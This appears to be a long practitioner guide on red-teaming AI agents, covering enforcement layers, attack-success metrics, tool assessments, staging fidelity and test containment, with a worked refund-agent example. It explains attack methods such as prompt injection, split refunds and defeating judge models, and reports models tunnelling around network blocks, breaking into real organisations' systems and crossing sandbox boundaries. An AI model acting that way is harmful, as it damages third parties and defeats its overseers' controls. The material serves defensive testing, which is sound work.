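# Red-teaming AI agents before production: adversarial scans of the whole system, including its enforcement layer

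## What is an adversarial scan of an AI agent, and why test the whole system?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. An adversarial scan is a planned batch of simulated attacks on an agent. Software generates and runs most of the attacks, and testers record and score every outcome. Developers run the scan before release on staging, a copy of the production system kept apart from real users and data. The copy contains everything that will go live: the model, its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and the enforcement layer. The enforcement layer is the set of controls outside the model that permit, block or hold the agent's inputs, actions or outputs.

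Adversarial scans are a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its adversary. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red" team played the Soviet side. Security testers borrowed it for mock attacks on companies' networks, and AI developers later adopted it, at first mostly for sessions in which people tried to get harmful text out of a chatbot. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, say the later move to automation happened because manual red teaming takes skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, so few organisations can repeat it often.

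### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. The developer writes the instructions, which describe the job and its limits and are sent to the model with every request. Tools are functions the model can call, such as one that sends an email. Memory carries information from one step or conversation to the next. Credentials are the passwords and keys the tools use to act on other systems. Professional testers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, single out credentials because an agent's access determines how much damage it can do.

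An invented example makes this concrete. A shop runs a refund agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders and pays refunds. A rule check blocks any refund above $500, and any refund to a payee other than the card that paid for the order. Refunds above $100 wait until a member of staff approves them. Now a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked:

1. The software around the model places the email in the model's input, below the shop's instructions and anything in memory about this customer.
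2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here it asks for the order record.
3. The software runs the lookup with the agent's database credentials and adds the result to the input.
4. The model produces a second call, for a $40 refund to the card on the order.
5. The payment tool runs with the shop's payment credentials, and the money moves.
6. The model writes a reply to the customer.

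The model only produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text to move the money. A control between the two can stop an action after the model has generated the request for it.

### Where the controls sit

| Control | Place on the path | What it does, or could do, for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Before text reaches the model (step 1) | Screens the email for planted instructions |
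| Rule check on tool calls | Between the model's call and the tool (steps 2 and 4) | Blocks refunds above $500 or to a new payee |
| Human approval | After the rule check, before the tool runs | Holds refunds above $100 for staff |
| Permissions and sandbox | Around the running tool (steps 3 and 5) | Lets the payment account issue refunds but no other transfers |
| Output filter | Between the model's reply and the customer (step 6) | Screens the reply for other customers' data |

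Filters work on text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for example, describes a filter with separate lists of allowed and blocked intents for user requests and agent answers. A filter on replies does not stop a bad refund that comes with a polite email, so the rule check on tool calls is especially important for agents that can spend money.

Rule checks vary widely in strictness. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four for *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. The loosest allows any call to a tool on an approved list, while the strictest allows only calls that the user's request authorises. Of 33 attack variants that would do harm if executed, the loosest check would admit 27 and the strictest 1.

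Permissions and sandboxes work at a lower level. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a tool can reach. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) argues for enforcing policy at this level, in the operating system, instead of relying on checking a tool call's arguments beforehand. The operating system can stop a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, whatever the call's arguments were.

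Human approval becomes less reliable when an agent can keep asking, because each bad request is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, the chance of missing at least one in ten independent bad requests is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised model that kept sending requests to a simulated reviewer, with no rule check to filter them first. Severe actions got through in every episode when the reviewer tired, and in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer didn't. These figures come from assumptions about reviewers, not observations of them.

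A sentence in the agent's instructions such as "never refund more than $500" is a request that the model may or may not follow, so it does not belong in the table. The testers on Mondaq report that many products implement their safety controls this way, sometimes in a file that the agent can edit.

### How an attack gets in

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one body of text, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as an instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces this weakness to the mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the agent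 reads while doing its job, such as a web page, a file or an email. The refund agent works for the shop, so an instruction hidden in a customer's email is indirect injection, even though the customer is also the person asking for the refund.

Before they write any attacks, testers need a threat model that states who the attacker is, what he can see and change, and what he wants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking whether the attacker can only send messages or can also plant text in tool results or write to memory. For the refund agent, the attacker might be anyone with an email address. He can place real orders, send emails and read the replies, but he cannot change the order database, the rule check or the screen where staff approve refunds. He wants money the shop does not owe him, or another customer's address.

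Aljumaily and colleagues define five attackers of increasing strength. The strongest is a fully compromised model, which follows every planted instruction and tries every attack in the library. This assumption is pessimistic about any real model, but it is useful for testing the enforcement layer. Since the model offers no resistance, the enforcement layer must have stopped any attack that fails.

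Testers usually summarize a scan by its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Suppose they send the refund agent 1,000 hostile emails. The model attempts a forbidden refund 400 times, and 30 of those refunds go through. The success rate is 40% if every attempted refund counts as a success, but 3% if only completed refunds count.

### How a scan differs from other tests

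In a penetration test, skilled people work within an agreed scope, break into a system by any route they find, and see how far they can get. They may go through the agent, a stolen password, or a badly configured server. The testers on Mondaq describe their agent work as closer to a penetration test than to typing clever prompts. A scan covers less ground, but developers can rerun the same batch of tests later and compare the results.

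A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that anyone can run. AgentDojo, developed at ETH Zurich, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings, one of them a bank. It is useful for comparing models and defences, but it contains none of the shop's instructions, tools or refund rules, so a good score on it is no evidence that the $500 limit works.

In open-ended red teaming, people explore without a fixed list of attacks, following hunches and changing course when they find something unexpected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* assigns them the attacks that automated tools tend to miss, especially those that unfold over several steps or depend on context, and recommends turning each discovery into an automated test. Scans built this way consist partly of attacks that people found earlier.

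### Why a test of the model alone misleads

A model that refuses a hostile request in chat may still carry it out through a tool call. The simplest test, which sends hostile requests to the model in a chat window and counts the refusals, would not detect this because it leaves out the agent's tools and controls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote each harmful request in three matched versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressed the model to comply. They ran these on five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and scored each tool call against 20 fixed rules. One rule, for example, flags a call that leaves out a required authorisation. Their main measure looks only at requests the model had already refused in chat:

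*divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat*

Without any added pressure, divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, which had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. The 10% makes Command R look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the instructions reduced divergence a lot for some models (from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B), but Qwen's was still 39%.

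The researchers recorded the calls without executing them. Their tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

Larger commercial models show the same thing, sometimes within a single interaction. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six in February 2026. When its instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text 266 times, but in 211 of those cases (79%) it had also made a forbidden tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. Newer models have since replaced both. The scoring was also strict, since most of the test's settings counted any call to a tool that holds sensitive data as forbidden.

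Chat refusals are some evidence of how a model will use its tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which training models to refuse in plain text also reduced their harmful tool calls, in three combinations of model and training recipe. With another model, similar training also suppressed legitimate calls. A developer can only tell which case applies by looking at the calls.

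A system can stop an attack that fools its model, so testing the model alone can overstate the risk. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiled a bank's written policy into a rule check and ran AgentDojo's banking attacks with and without it. Without the check, the agent issued the call the attacker wanted in 142 of 288 pairings of task and attack, and 134 attacks succeeded (46.5%). With the check, the agent issued such a call about as often, in 122 pairings, but the check blocked all 122 and no attack succeeded. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79% to 71%, a difference that could be chance in a sample this small. All three authors work for the company that built NOMOS.

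*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests a closer match to the refund agent. Uchibeke also has a commercial interest, since his company makes the rule check being tested. He took 4,371 attacks that people had written for a prize contest and replayed them in a simulated bank against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The relevant comparison covers 68,970 matched pairs of runs under policies that allowed some payees and forbade others. The models paid a forbidden payee in 105 runs without the check and in none with it, although they requested payments in almost the same number of runs (25,362 without the check and 25,420 with it).

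A model-only count can easily overstate the danger. In the same data, the models on their own requested a payment in 79% of runs under one policy, but nearly all of those requests named the approved payee, as the agent's instructions allowed. Only 25 of 34,972 runs sent money anywhere else.

A working rule check does not appear to make the model behave better, either. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in attempted forbidden calls when their own enforcement tool was blocking them, though their sample could have missed a drop of less than about ten percentage points. The blocking did reduce how much private data reached the agent's replies. So for every attack, a scan has to log both whether the model attempted the forbidden action and whether the action happened.

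The scan also has to include attacks that the rules permit. In 8 of the 288 pairings with the check switched on, the agent in Yu and colleagues' test sent an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the bank's policy allowed. The refund agent is open to the same kind of attack. If a customer lies about the cracked kettle, the $40 refund is under both limits and goes back to the card that paid for it, so no staff member reviews the claim. Because the rule check allows the refund, the outcome depends entirely on the model.

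## How is the enforcement layer itself tested?

Testers check the enforcement layer with component tests and end-to-end tests, and a control can pass either kind and fail the other. In a component test, they leave out the model and send forbidden actions directly to a single control. In an end-to-end test, they attack the complete agent from outside, as a real attacker would, and check whether anything forbidden happened.

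### Component tests and end-to-end tests

A component test of the refund agent's rule check is a list of tool calls, each paired with the correct decision. The check should block a $501 refund and allow a $500 one. It should also block a $40 refund to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. Testers should add awkward calls, such as a negative amount, an amount in yen or a refund with no payee. The list also needs many legitimate refunds, because without them, a check that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

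Component tests exercise a control far more often than attacks on the whole agent do. Without the rule check, the models in Uchibeke's simulated bank paid a forbidden payee in only about one run in 657, so attacks like those give the check very few chances to fail. If the developer later switches to a model that is easier to fool, the check will matter much more.

A Microsoft post describes a developer who commits a policy file with a typo that silently disables every blocking rule. If the model happens to refuse all the attacks in an end-to-end scan, the scan passes and nobody notices the typo. A component test exposes the typo by failing on the first forbidden call.

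End-to-end tests find faults in the connections between parts. Suppose the rule check reads amounts in cents and the payment tool reads them in dollars. The model requests a refund of 45,000. The check treats this as $450 and allows it, and the tool pays out $45,000. Each part could have passed its own tests, because each handles its own unit correctly.

In a useful intermediate test, testers replace the model with a script that issues every forbidden call on the list, and leave everything after the model unchanged. The script is a simple version of the fully compromised model that Aljumaily and colleagues used. It lets testers send many forbidden calls down the real path without first finding an email that fools the model.

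### What to record for each attack

Besides the attempt and the outcome, the log needs to show which controls received the request and whether one of them blocked it. Testers should take the outcome from the payment records on staging, since the model's reply to the customer may be wrong. Five runs against the refund agent might look like this:

| What the attacker asks for | Did the agent attempt it? | Which control received the call? | What stopped it? | Did it take effect? |
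|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 to the original card | No | None | The model did not make the call | No |
| $900 to the original card | Yes | Rule check | Rule check | No |
| $60 to a new card | Yes | Rule check, which timed out | Nothing | Yes |
| $60 as a gift card for someone else | Yes | None | Nothing | Yes |
| $60 as a gift card for someone else | Yes | None | The gift card tool crashed | No |

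No money left the shop in three of these runs, but only one of those three is evidence that the rule check works. In the last run, the shop was lucky. Testers who record only whether the attack succeeded can't tell the three runs apart.

### How an action can get past a control

A control only works on requests that reach it, so every request must pass through it, a requirement security engineers call "complete mediation". The refund agent has a refund tool, but it may also have a gift card tool that nobody thought of as a way to pay refunds. If it can run code, that code might contact the payment company directly with the shop's credentials. The easiest way to find these routes around the control is to list every account that can pay a customer, find out which of them the agent can use, and try a forbidden payment through each.

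Testers shouldn't assume an agent will stop at the first blocked route. In a test described on Mondaq, an agent lost one route to the outside network and then tried several tunnelling services on its own, treating the block as a problem to solve for the user.

An agent may also be able to change the control. When the same testers deleted one agent's safety rules from files it could edit, the agent became even more willing to help plan attacks. Testers can check for this access without involving the model by logging in with the agent's account and trying to edit the policy file, restart the rule check and change its settings. The operating system should refuse every attempt.

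Another test is whether the control judges sequences of actions or only single ones. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that checks agents' tool calls against a written policy. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, it does not detect malicious workflows made up of individually allowed actions. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* lists detection of these workflows on the roadmap. Microsoft (2026) reports that its red teamers also got past human approval with chains of steps, none of which clearly called for review.

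To enforce a limit on total refunds, the rule check has to keep a running total for each order. Testers therefore need to send it sequences of refunds, some spread over several days and some simultaneous. If the stored total is $450, two simultaneous $40 refunds could each pass the check but together bring the total to $530, over the limit.

Finally, testers need to know what happens when a control breaks. A control fails closed if the action stops when the control crashes or times out, and fails open if the action goes ahead. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for the toolkit, requires every enforcement component to deny or isolate on an internal error and never silently permit, but a developer still has to check that the installed system does this. Microsoft's *Chaos Testing Your AI Agents with Agent SRE* recommends causing such failures deliberately, such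 as by making tools time out or removing policies. For the refund agent, testers would stop the rule check, delay its responses and delete its policy file in turn, requesting a forbidden refund each time. They should also try to cause the failure from outside with very long or malformed requests, because an attacker who can do this to a check that fails open can disable it at will.

### From the record to a failure rate

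Suppose testers send the refund agent 1,000 hostile emails, each asking for one forbidden refund. Call this the single-refund set. The agent attempts a forbidden refund 120 times. The rule check stops 114 of those attempts, and 6 take effect:

*attempt rate = 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%*

*miss rate = 6 ÷ 120 = 5%*

*overall rate = 6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6% = 12% × 5%*

According to the log, four of the six refunds that got through were issued as gift cards, which the system never sent to the rule check, and the other two went through while the check was timing out. All six were below $100, so staff didn't have to approve them. When the testers hand the same 120 refunds directly to the rule check, it blocks every one, so the rules are fine. The developer needs to fix the gift card tool and the handling of timeouts.

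Now suppose the shop's policy also limits the total refunded on an order to $500, but the rule check looks at each refund separately. The testers write a split-refund set of 1,000 emails, each asking for several refunds on one order, all under $100 and all to the original card. Six refunds of $95, for example, come to $570. The agent tries to exceed the $500 limit 80 times. The rule check stops none of these attempts, and 60 take effect. The other 20 fail because the order cost less than $500 and the payment service declines to refund more than the customer paid.

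| | Single-refund set | Split-refund set |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) |
| Took effect | 6 (0.6%) | 60 (6%) |
| Share of attempts missed | 5% | 75% |

The agent attempted fewer forbidden refunds in the split-refund set, but ten times as many took effect.

Rates from the two sets should not be combined, because a miss rate depends on the attacks as well as on the control. The rule check's 5% miss rate on the single-refund set applies only to the attacks used to measure it. Multiplying it by the 8% attempt rate from the split-refund set would give an overall rate of 0.4%, or 4 refunds, when the real number was 60. Multiplying works within a single set because the miss rate then covers exactly the attempts that the attempt rate counted.

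Multiplying the miss rates of two controls can understate how many attacks get past both, even when testers measure both controls on the same attacks. Suppose the input filter lets through 10% of attacks, and the rule check on its own would miss 5%. Multiplying gives 0.5%, but this is right only if the two controls fail independently. If every attack that beats the rule check also gets past the filter, the true rate is 5%, ten times higher. Such overlap is quite plausible here, since a polite email about several small refunds contains nothing suspicious for the filter to find, and each refund is within the rules. To get the real figure, testers have to send the attacks through both controls together and count how many get through.

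### Why NVIDIA prefers controls outside the model

In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's AI Red Team describes six months of attacking agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same faults, whatever software the developers had built on:

- The agent answered people who had no business using it.
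- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and keys in plain text.

NVIDIA describes the sample as "multiple" agents, so these findings show which faults recur, not how common they are.

The faults make each other worse. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. The team could misuse those credentials through the agent, and often copied them and used them elsewhere. Removing the command tool did not always prevent code execution, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later runs.

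The defence the team saw most often was a line in the agent's instructions telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour. Some developers added a second model to judge the inputs or outputs. The team could reliably defeat both defences by presenting a harmful request as legitimate, approaching it in small steps, or hiding it in a normal workflow. Hiding it works well against coding agents because they routinely install packages and run tests, so a judging model tends to approve those commands even though they can run an attacker's code. NVIDIA's basic objection is that a control built from a language model is as unpredictable as the model it guards.

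This unpredictability also makes such a control harder to test. If a rule check written in ordinary code blocks a $501 refund once, it should block the same call under the same conditions next time, but a judging model might not. If the model wrongly allows a particular refund one time in 20, it still has a 36% chance of blocking that refund 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰). Testers would have to repeat every case many times and vary the wording.

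Controls outside the model made attacks harder but didn't stop them all. Where developers had restricted network connections properly, the team had to do everything through the agent, steering around output filters and restarting sessions when the agent began to refuse. This was slower and less reliable. Although the network restrictions worked as intended, the team could still often get credentials out through the chat, because the agent could read them and would repeat them. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping long-lived secrets away from the agent and giving it short-lived credentials with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

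NVIDIA's post suggests its own sandbox, OpenShell, as one option, so the company has a product to promote. But its argument doesn't depend on OpenShell, and it fits the results from the two simulated banks, where rule checks stopped payments that the models had requested. Fixed rules can't settle some questions, such as whether the customer's kettle really arrived cracked. NVIDIA recommends deterministic controls as the "first line of defense", and a developer could still put a judging model behind them for such questions.

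### What automated tools actually test

Teams that use an existing tool instead of writing their own scan should check whether the tool observes the agent's actions or only its text.

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is Microsoft's free software for automated red teaming. It sends attacks to a model, adapts them over several turns, scores the replies and keeps a log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), produced jointly with the OWASP AI Exchange, finds that PyRIT does all of this well but cannot natively run agents, call tools or perform "system-level enforcement validation". The report rates its support at 95% or more for core red teaming, 80% for testing agents through prompts, and 40% for validating the system as a whole. These percentages are the assessors' ratings of PyRIT's features, not the share of real faults it would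 catch.

In the report's role-escalation tests, a tester can use PyRIT to tell a model that it is now an administrator, then ask for something only an administrator may do. Any roles and permissions are simulated, so the test doesn't exercise real access controls. If the model refuses, the tester learns how the model responds, but not whether real permissions would have blocked the request.

PyRIT could score the refund agent wrongly in two ways. It could score "I have refunded $900" as a successful attack even though the rule check had blocked the payment. It could also score a polite refusal as safe even though the agent had already sent the money, the pattern that Cartagena and Teixeira found.

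This is a good reason to add to PyRIT, but not to avoid it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) advises teams to record the actual tool calls separately and compare the model's responses with the agent's actions. PyRIT can send its attacks to an ordinary web address, so testers could point it at the agent on staging and match its conversation log with the logs from the rule check and the payment tool. The assessment also covers PyRIT itself, not every product built on it. Microsoft (2025) announced that its AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT, could probe agentic systems as well as models.

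Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released on 2 April 2026, is an enforcement layer with its own red-team command. The consultancy Rubinlake notes in its assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, that the packages are still in public preview and that an independent code review reported 15 ways to bypass the toolkit. Rubinlake advises users to assume that these bypasses apply to their own installation until they have checked their version.

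Microsoft's *Red-Team Testing Your AI Agents*, a tutorial for the toolkit, presents two different checks under that one command. The first grades the wording of the agent's instructions by searching a folder of text files for defences against 12 types of attack. The tutorial's sample instructions for a payment agent score 100 out of 100. They include a line telling the model to limit excessive requests and another requiring authentication for payments, but the grade would be the same even if no software limited requests or checked anyone's identity. To fix a missing defence, the tutorial recommends adding a sentence, such as one telling the model to handle special characters safely. The added sentence may improve the model's behaviour a little, but checking for it doesn't test enforcement.

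The other check runs five attack playbooks, which are short scripted attacks with 13 steps in total. They cover prompt injection, privilege escalation, data theft, misuse of tool combinations and collusion between agents. The default passing score for a playbook is 70%, and the tutorial suggests 90% for critical agents. If the steps count equally, the higher threshold makes no difference, because a playbook with two or three steps can't score between 67% and 100%.

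The tutorial doesn't show the playbooks attacking a running agent, although it says they run against "governance controls" and advises strengthening the policy rules after a failure. The command takes the target's name, but no web address, policy file or credentials. The tutorial also includes an automated job for every code change, which downloads the code, installs the toolkit, runs the checks and saves a report, but never starts an agent. The playbooks might load policy rules to test in some other way, but the tutorial doesn't describe how.

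The sample results don't help much. In the tutorial's example report, the instructions and all five playbooks score 100, yet the overall score is 92, with no explanation for the missing 8 points. One of those playbooks covers tool combinations, although Microsoft acknowledges elsewhere that the toolkit does not connect individually allowed calls into a malicious sequence. Both could be true, since a policy can ban particular combinations of tools, but a developer who relied on that playbook's score could easily miss the split refunds.

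Another part of the toolkit, its chaos-testing engine, has attack types with similar names, and Microsoft documents its workings in more detail. In the draft specification, injecting a fault means recording an event. In the example code in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, the developer's own software has to apply the fault, and the developer then types in the success rates with and without it. The engine divides one by the other:

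*resilience score = success rate during the attack ÷ normal success rate × 100*

The example's rates of 85% and 99% give a score of 86, which fails because the success rate must stay at or above 90% of normal. If "success" means finishing ordinary tasks, an agent could score 100 while paying every attacker, as long as it also served every honest customer. This doesn't prove that the playbooks work the same way, but it does show that a report may name an attack that nobody carried out.

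Developers can check whether their playbooks test the refund limit by removing the limit on staging, confirming that a $501 refund now goes through, and running the playbooks again. If the score is still 100, the playbooks were not testing the limit.

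## What must a staging environment copy, and how is the test contained?

A scan attacks the staging copy, so its result carries over to production only where the two match. A mismatch can cause a false pass, in which an attack fails on staging but would work in production, or a false failure, in which an attack works only on staging. Some differences are necessary because testers have to keep the copy away from real money, real customers and other companies' systems.

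### What has to match

For the refund agent, these mismatches would mislead testers:

| Part | Difference between staging and production | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Staging runs a newer model that is harder to fool | False pass |
| Instructions | Staging has last month's text, without the current warning about commands hidden in emails | False failure |
| Tool definitions | Staging has no gift card tool, so no attack can use it | False pass |
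| Policy rules | Staging limits total refunds per order; production limits only each refund | False pass on split refunds |
| Policy mode | The rule check blocks on staging but only logs in production | False pass |
| Identities and permissions | The staging payment account can pay only the original card; the production account can pay anyone | False pass |
| Memory | Staging starts empty; production holds notes that attackers may have planted | False pass |
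| Approval step | A script on staging approves every request that staff would review | False failure |

Staging should copy the exact wording of each tool's description, because the model uses it to choose tools and even a small rewording can change which one it calls. Testers should also request an exact model version. Some providers offer a name that always points to their latest version, so staging and production can end up on different versions without anyone changing anything. The provider's filters should match production too, since special test access with weaker filters can produce failures that wouldn't happen in production.

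The simplest safeguard is to build staging and production from the same files, store the version of every part with the scan results, and compare those versions with what is running in production at release.

### Mock tools, simulated services and test accounts

The simplest substitute for the payment tool is a mock, which returns a fixed reply such as "refund issued" and does nothing else. Testers can see whether the agent requested a forbidden refund and whether the rule check blocked it, and they have almost nothing to reset afterwards. But a mock doesn't keep track of money. After six refunds of $95, the order still shows nothing refunded, and the mock accepts the sixth even if a real payment service would decline it.

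A second language model can also simulate the tools by generating a plausible answer to any call. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes attack simulations that worked this way. Testers don't have to write a reply for every possible call, but the model's later answers may not reflect a refund it confirmed a minute earlier.

A simulated service is a working imitation with its own database. It records each refund and refuses to return more than the customer paid, so it can expose both split refunds and two refunds that arrive at the same moment. Testers reset it by restoring a saved copy of the database. Someone has to build and update it, and it will contain its builder's misunderstandings. If the builder wrongly thinks the payment company counts in cents, the simulation will count in cents, and the scan won't find the error.

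Many payment companies offer test accounts with fake cards. These run on the company's own software, so they show how its real formats, errors and delays affect the agent. But they have usage limits, and the shop may need permission to send hostile traffic. A test account may also skip the company's fraud checks, which can cause false failures. The shop can't reset the payment company's records between attacks, so testers need a fresh order for each one. A reasonable compromise is to run most attacks against a simulated service, then repeat the successful ones and a sample of the others on test accounts.

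Leftovers from one attack can affect the next. In a test that reached a real company's system, described below, a Claude model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Starting each attack in a clean environment prevents this. Similarly, when Anthropic's claude.ai assistant runs code, the files last for only one session. Testers shouldn't reset the environment in the middle of an attack, though. If one email plants a false note in memory and another uses it a week later, both belong to the same run.

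### Planted markers

Invented customer records let testers attack the agent without exposing anyone's data. They can also contain markers, which are made-up values that appear nowhere else. Suppose one staging customer lives at 27 Quillmere Row, a street that doesn't exist. If that address turns up in a reply to a different customer, the agent has leaked it.

Testers should plant a different marker in each place the agent can read, such as the order database, its memory and the staff notes, so that they can trace a leaked value to its source. They should also change the markers for every run, because an old marker in a new run means the reset failed.

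The search has to cover tool calls, web requests and saved files as well as replies. A simple text search will miss an address that the agent has translated or encoded. Some markers, such as a fake password that works nowhere, avoid this problem by alerting the testers when anyone tries to use them.

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, the cloud service built on PyRIT, looks instead for data in a sensitive format. According to Microsoft, it counts a match whether the data is real or the model made it up, so an invented bank account number would count as a leak even if the agent had never seen a real one. Markers avoid this error because the model is very unlikely to invent 27 Quillmere Row. But a missing marker means little if the agent never opened the record, so the log has to include what the agent read.

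### What Microsoft's agent can't simulate

In December 2025, Microsoft listed several limits in documentation covering both the older and newer versions of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft repeated these three in its June 2026 documentation for the older version:

- The data is synthetic, so it doesn't represent the data that real agents handle.
- The mock tools can only retrieve synthetic data. They can't imitate a tool's behaviour.
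- The service has no completely locked-down sandbox, so Microsoft restrains the attacks to avoid real-world effects.

The second limit would matter most for the refund agent. A tool that only retrieves data can show that an email tricked the agent into requesting a refund, but not that six refunds together exceeded the order limit.

The December documentation also excludes function tool calls, browser automation and any agent hosted outside Foundry. If the shop wrote its refund tool as an ordinary function, the service wouldn't support it. Microsoft describes the tests for data leakage and prohibited actions as single-turn and English-only, although the sample code in its *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* specifies five turns. Developers should check the results for the number of turns each attack used.

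Microsoft recommends running these tests in a "purple environment", a non-production environment with production-like resources. Developers have to make much of it realistic themselves. Microsoft's service is still useful for finding which adversarial requests the agent complies with, and a simulated payment service can then show what those requests would have done.

### Does an agent behave differently when it recognises a test?

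Strange customer names, empty order histories and emails that sound machine-written can all reveal to an agent that it is being tested. The agent may then behave better than it would in production, though recent measurements from Anthropic suggest that it can also behave worse.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and thought the people were bots or actors.

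This doesn't prove that the belief caused the harm. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and "none of this is real" is also a convenient excuse for finishing a task. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of a real incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The percentages are probably inflated, since Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

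A model may also respond differently when it believes it is being observed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. That result is about the model's answers to questions, so it may not apply to its actions.

Developers can check whether their agent acts differently when it detects a test by sending each attack in two versions, one surrounded by realistic records and one with obvious signs of a test. If the agent attempts forbidden refunds at different rates, the realistic version is probably the better guide to production. This is much less of a concern for the rule check, since its decisions don't depend on whether the model detects a test.

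### How tests reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. The testers had told each model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. These were capability tests, which measure how well a model can hack, so the models ran without their usual safeguards. A scan of a refund agent has a different purpose, but it also depends on a sealed environment.

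Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment, run by an outside testing company called Irregular, had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

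Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. It later found a seventh, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report hadn't noticed anything. A short trial could easily miss breaches this rare, but testers can check for an open network connection without waiting for a model to misuse it.

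Meta disclosed a similar case in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Irregular told NPR (2026) that this was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's. OpenAI also reported that its models had reached the public internet during tests meant to be isolated, because of a misconfiguration at Irregular. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI adds that one fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and that the model attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as "unintentionally made available".

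Two other incidents had different causes. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

An agent doing ordinary work, such as issuing refunds, can try to get around its restrictions even when nobody has told it to hack anything. Anthropic also simulated software tasks that a model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

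### Containing the scan

After the July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to add several more layers, most of which would also suit a scan of an ordinary agent.

**Network limits.** Anthropic's test environments have no internet access by default. Their only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for it stay outside the environment. Testers verify this setup before every evaluation. The refund agent might also need to reach a test payment account, so its testers would allow that address and block the rest. Before each scan, they should try to reach an outside website and the production database from inside staging, and both attempts should fail. Fictional companies should have web addresses ending in .test, which internet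 standards reserve for testing, so that no real company can share one.

Anthropic also recommends having the model try to escape the sandbox before the evaluation starts, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first.

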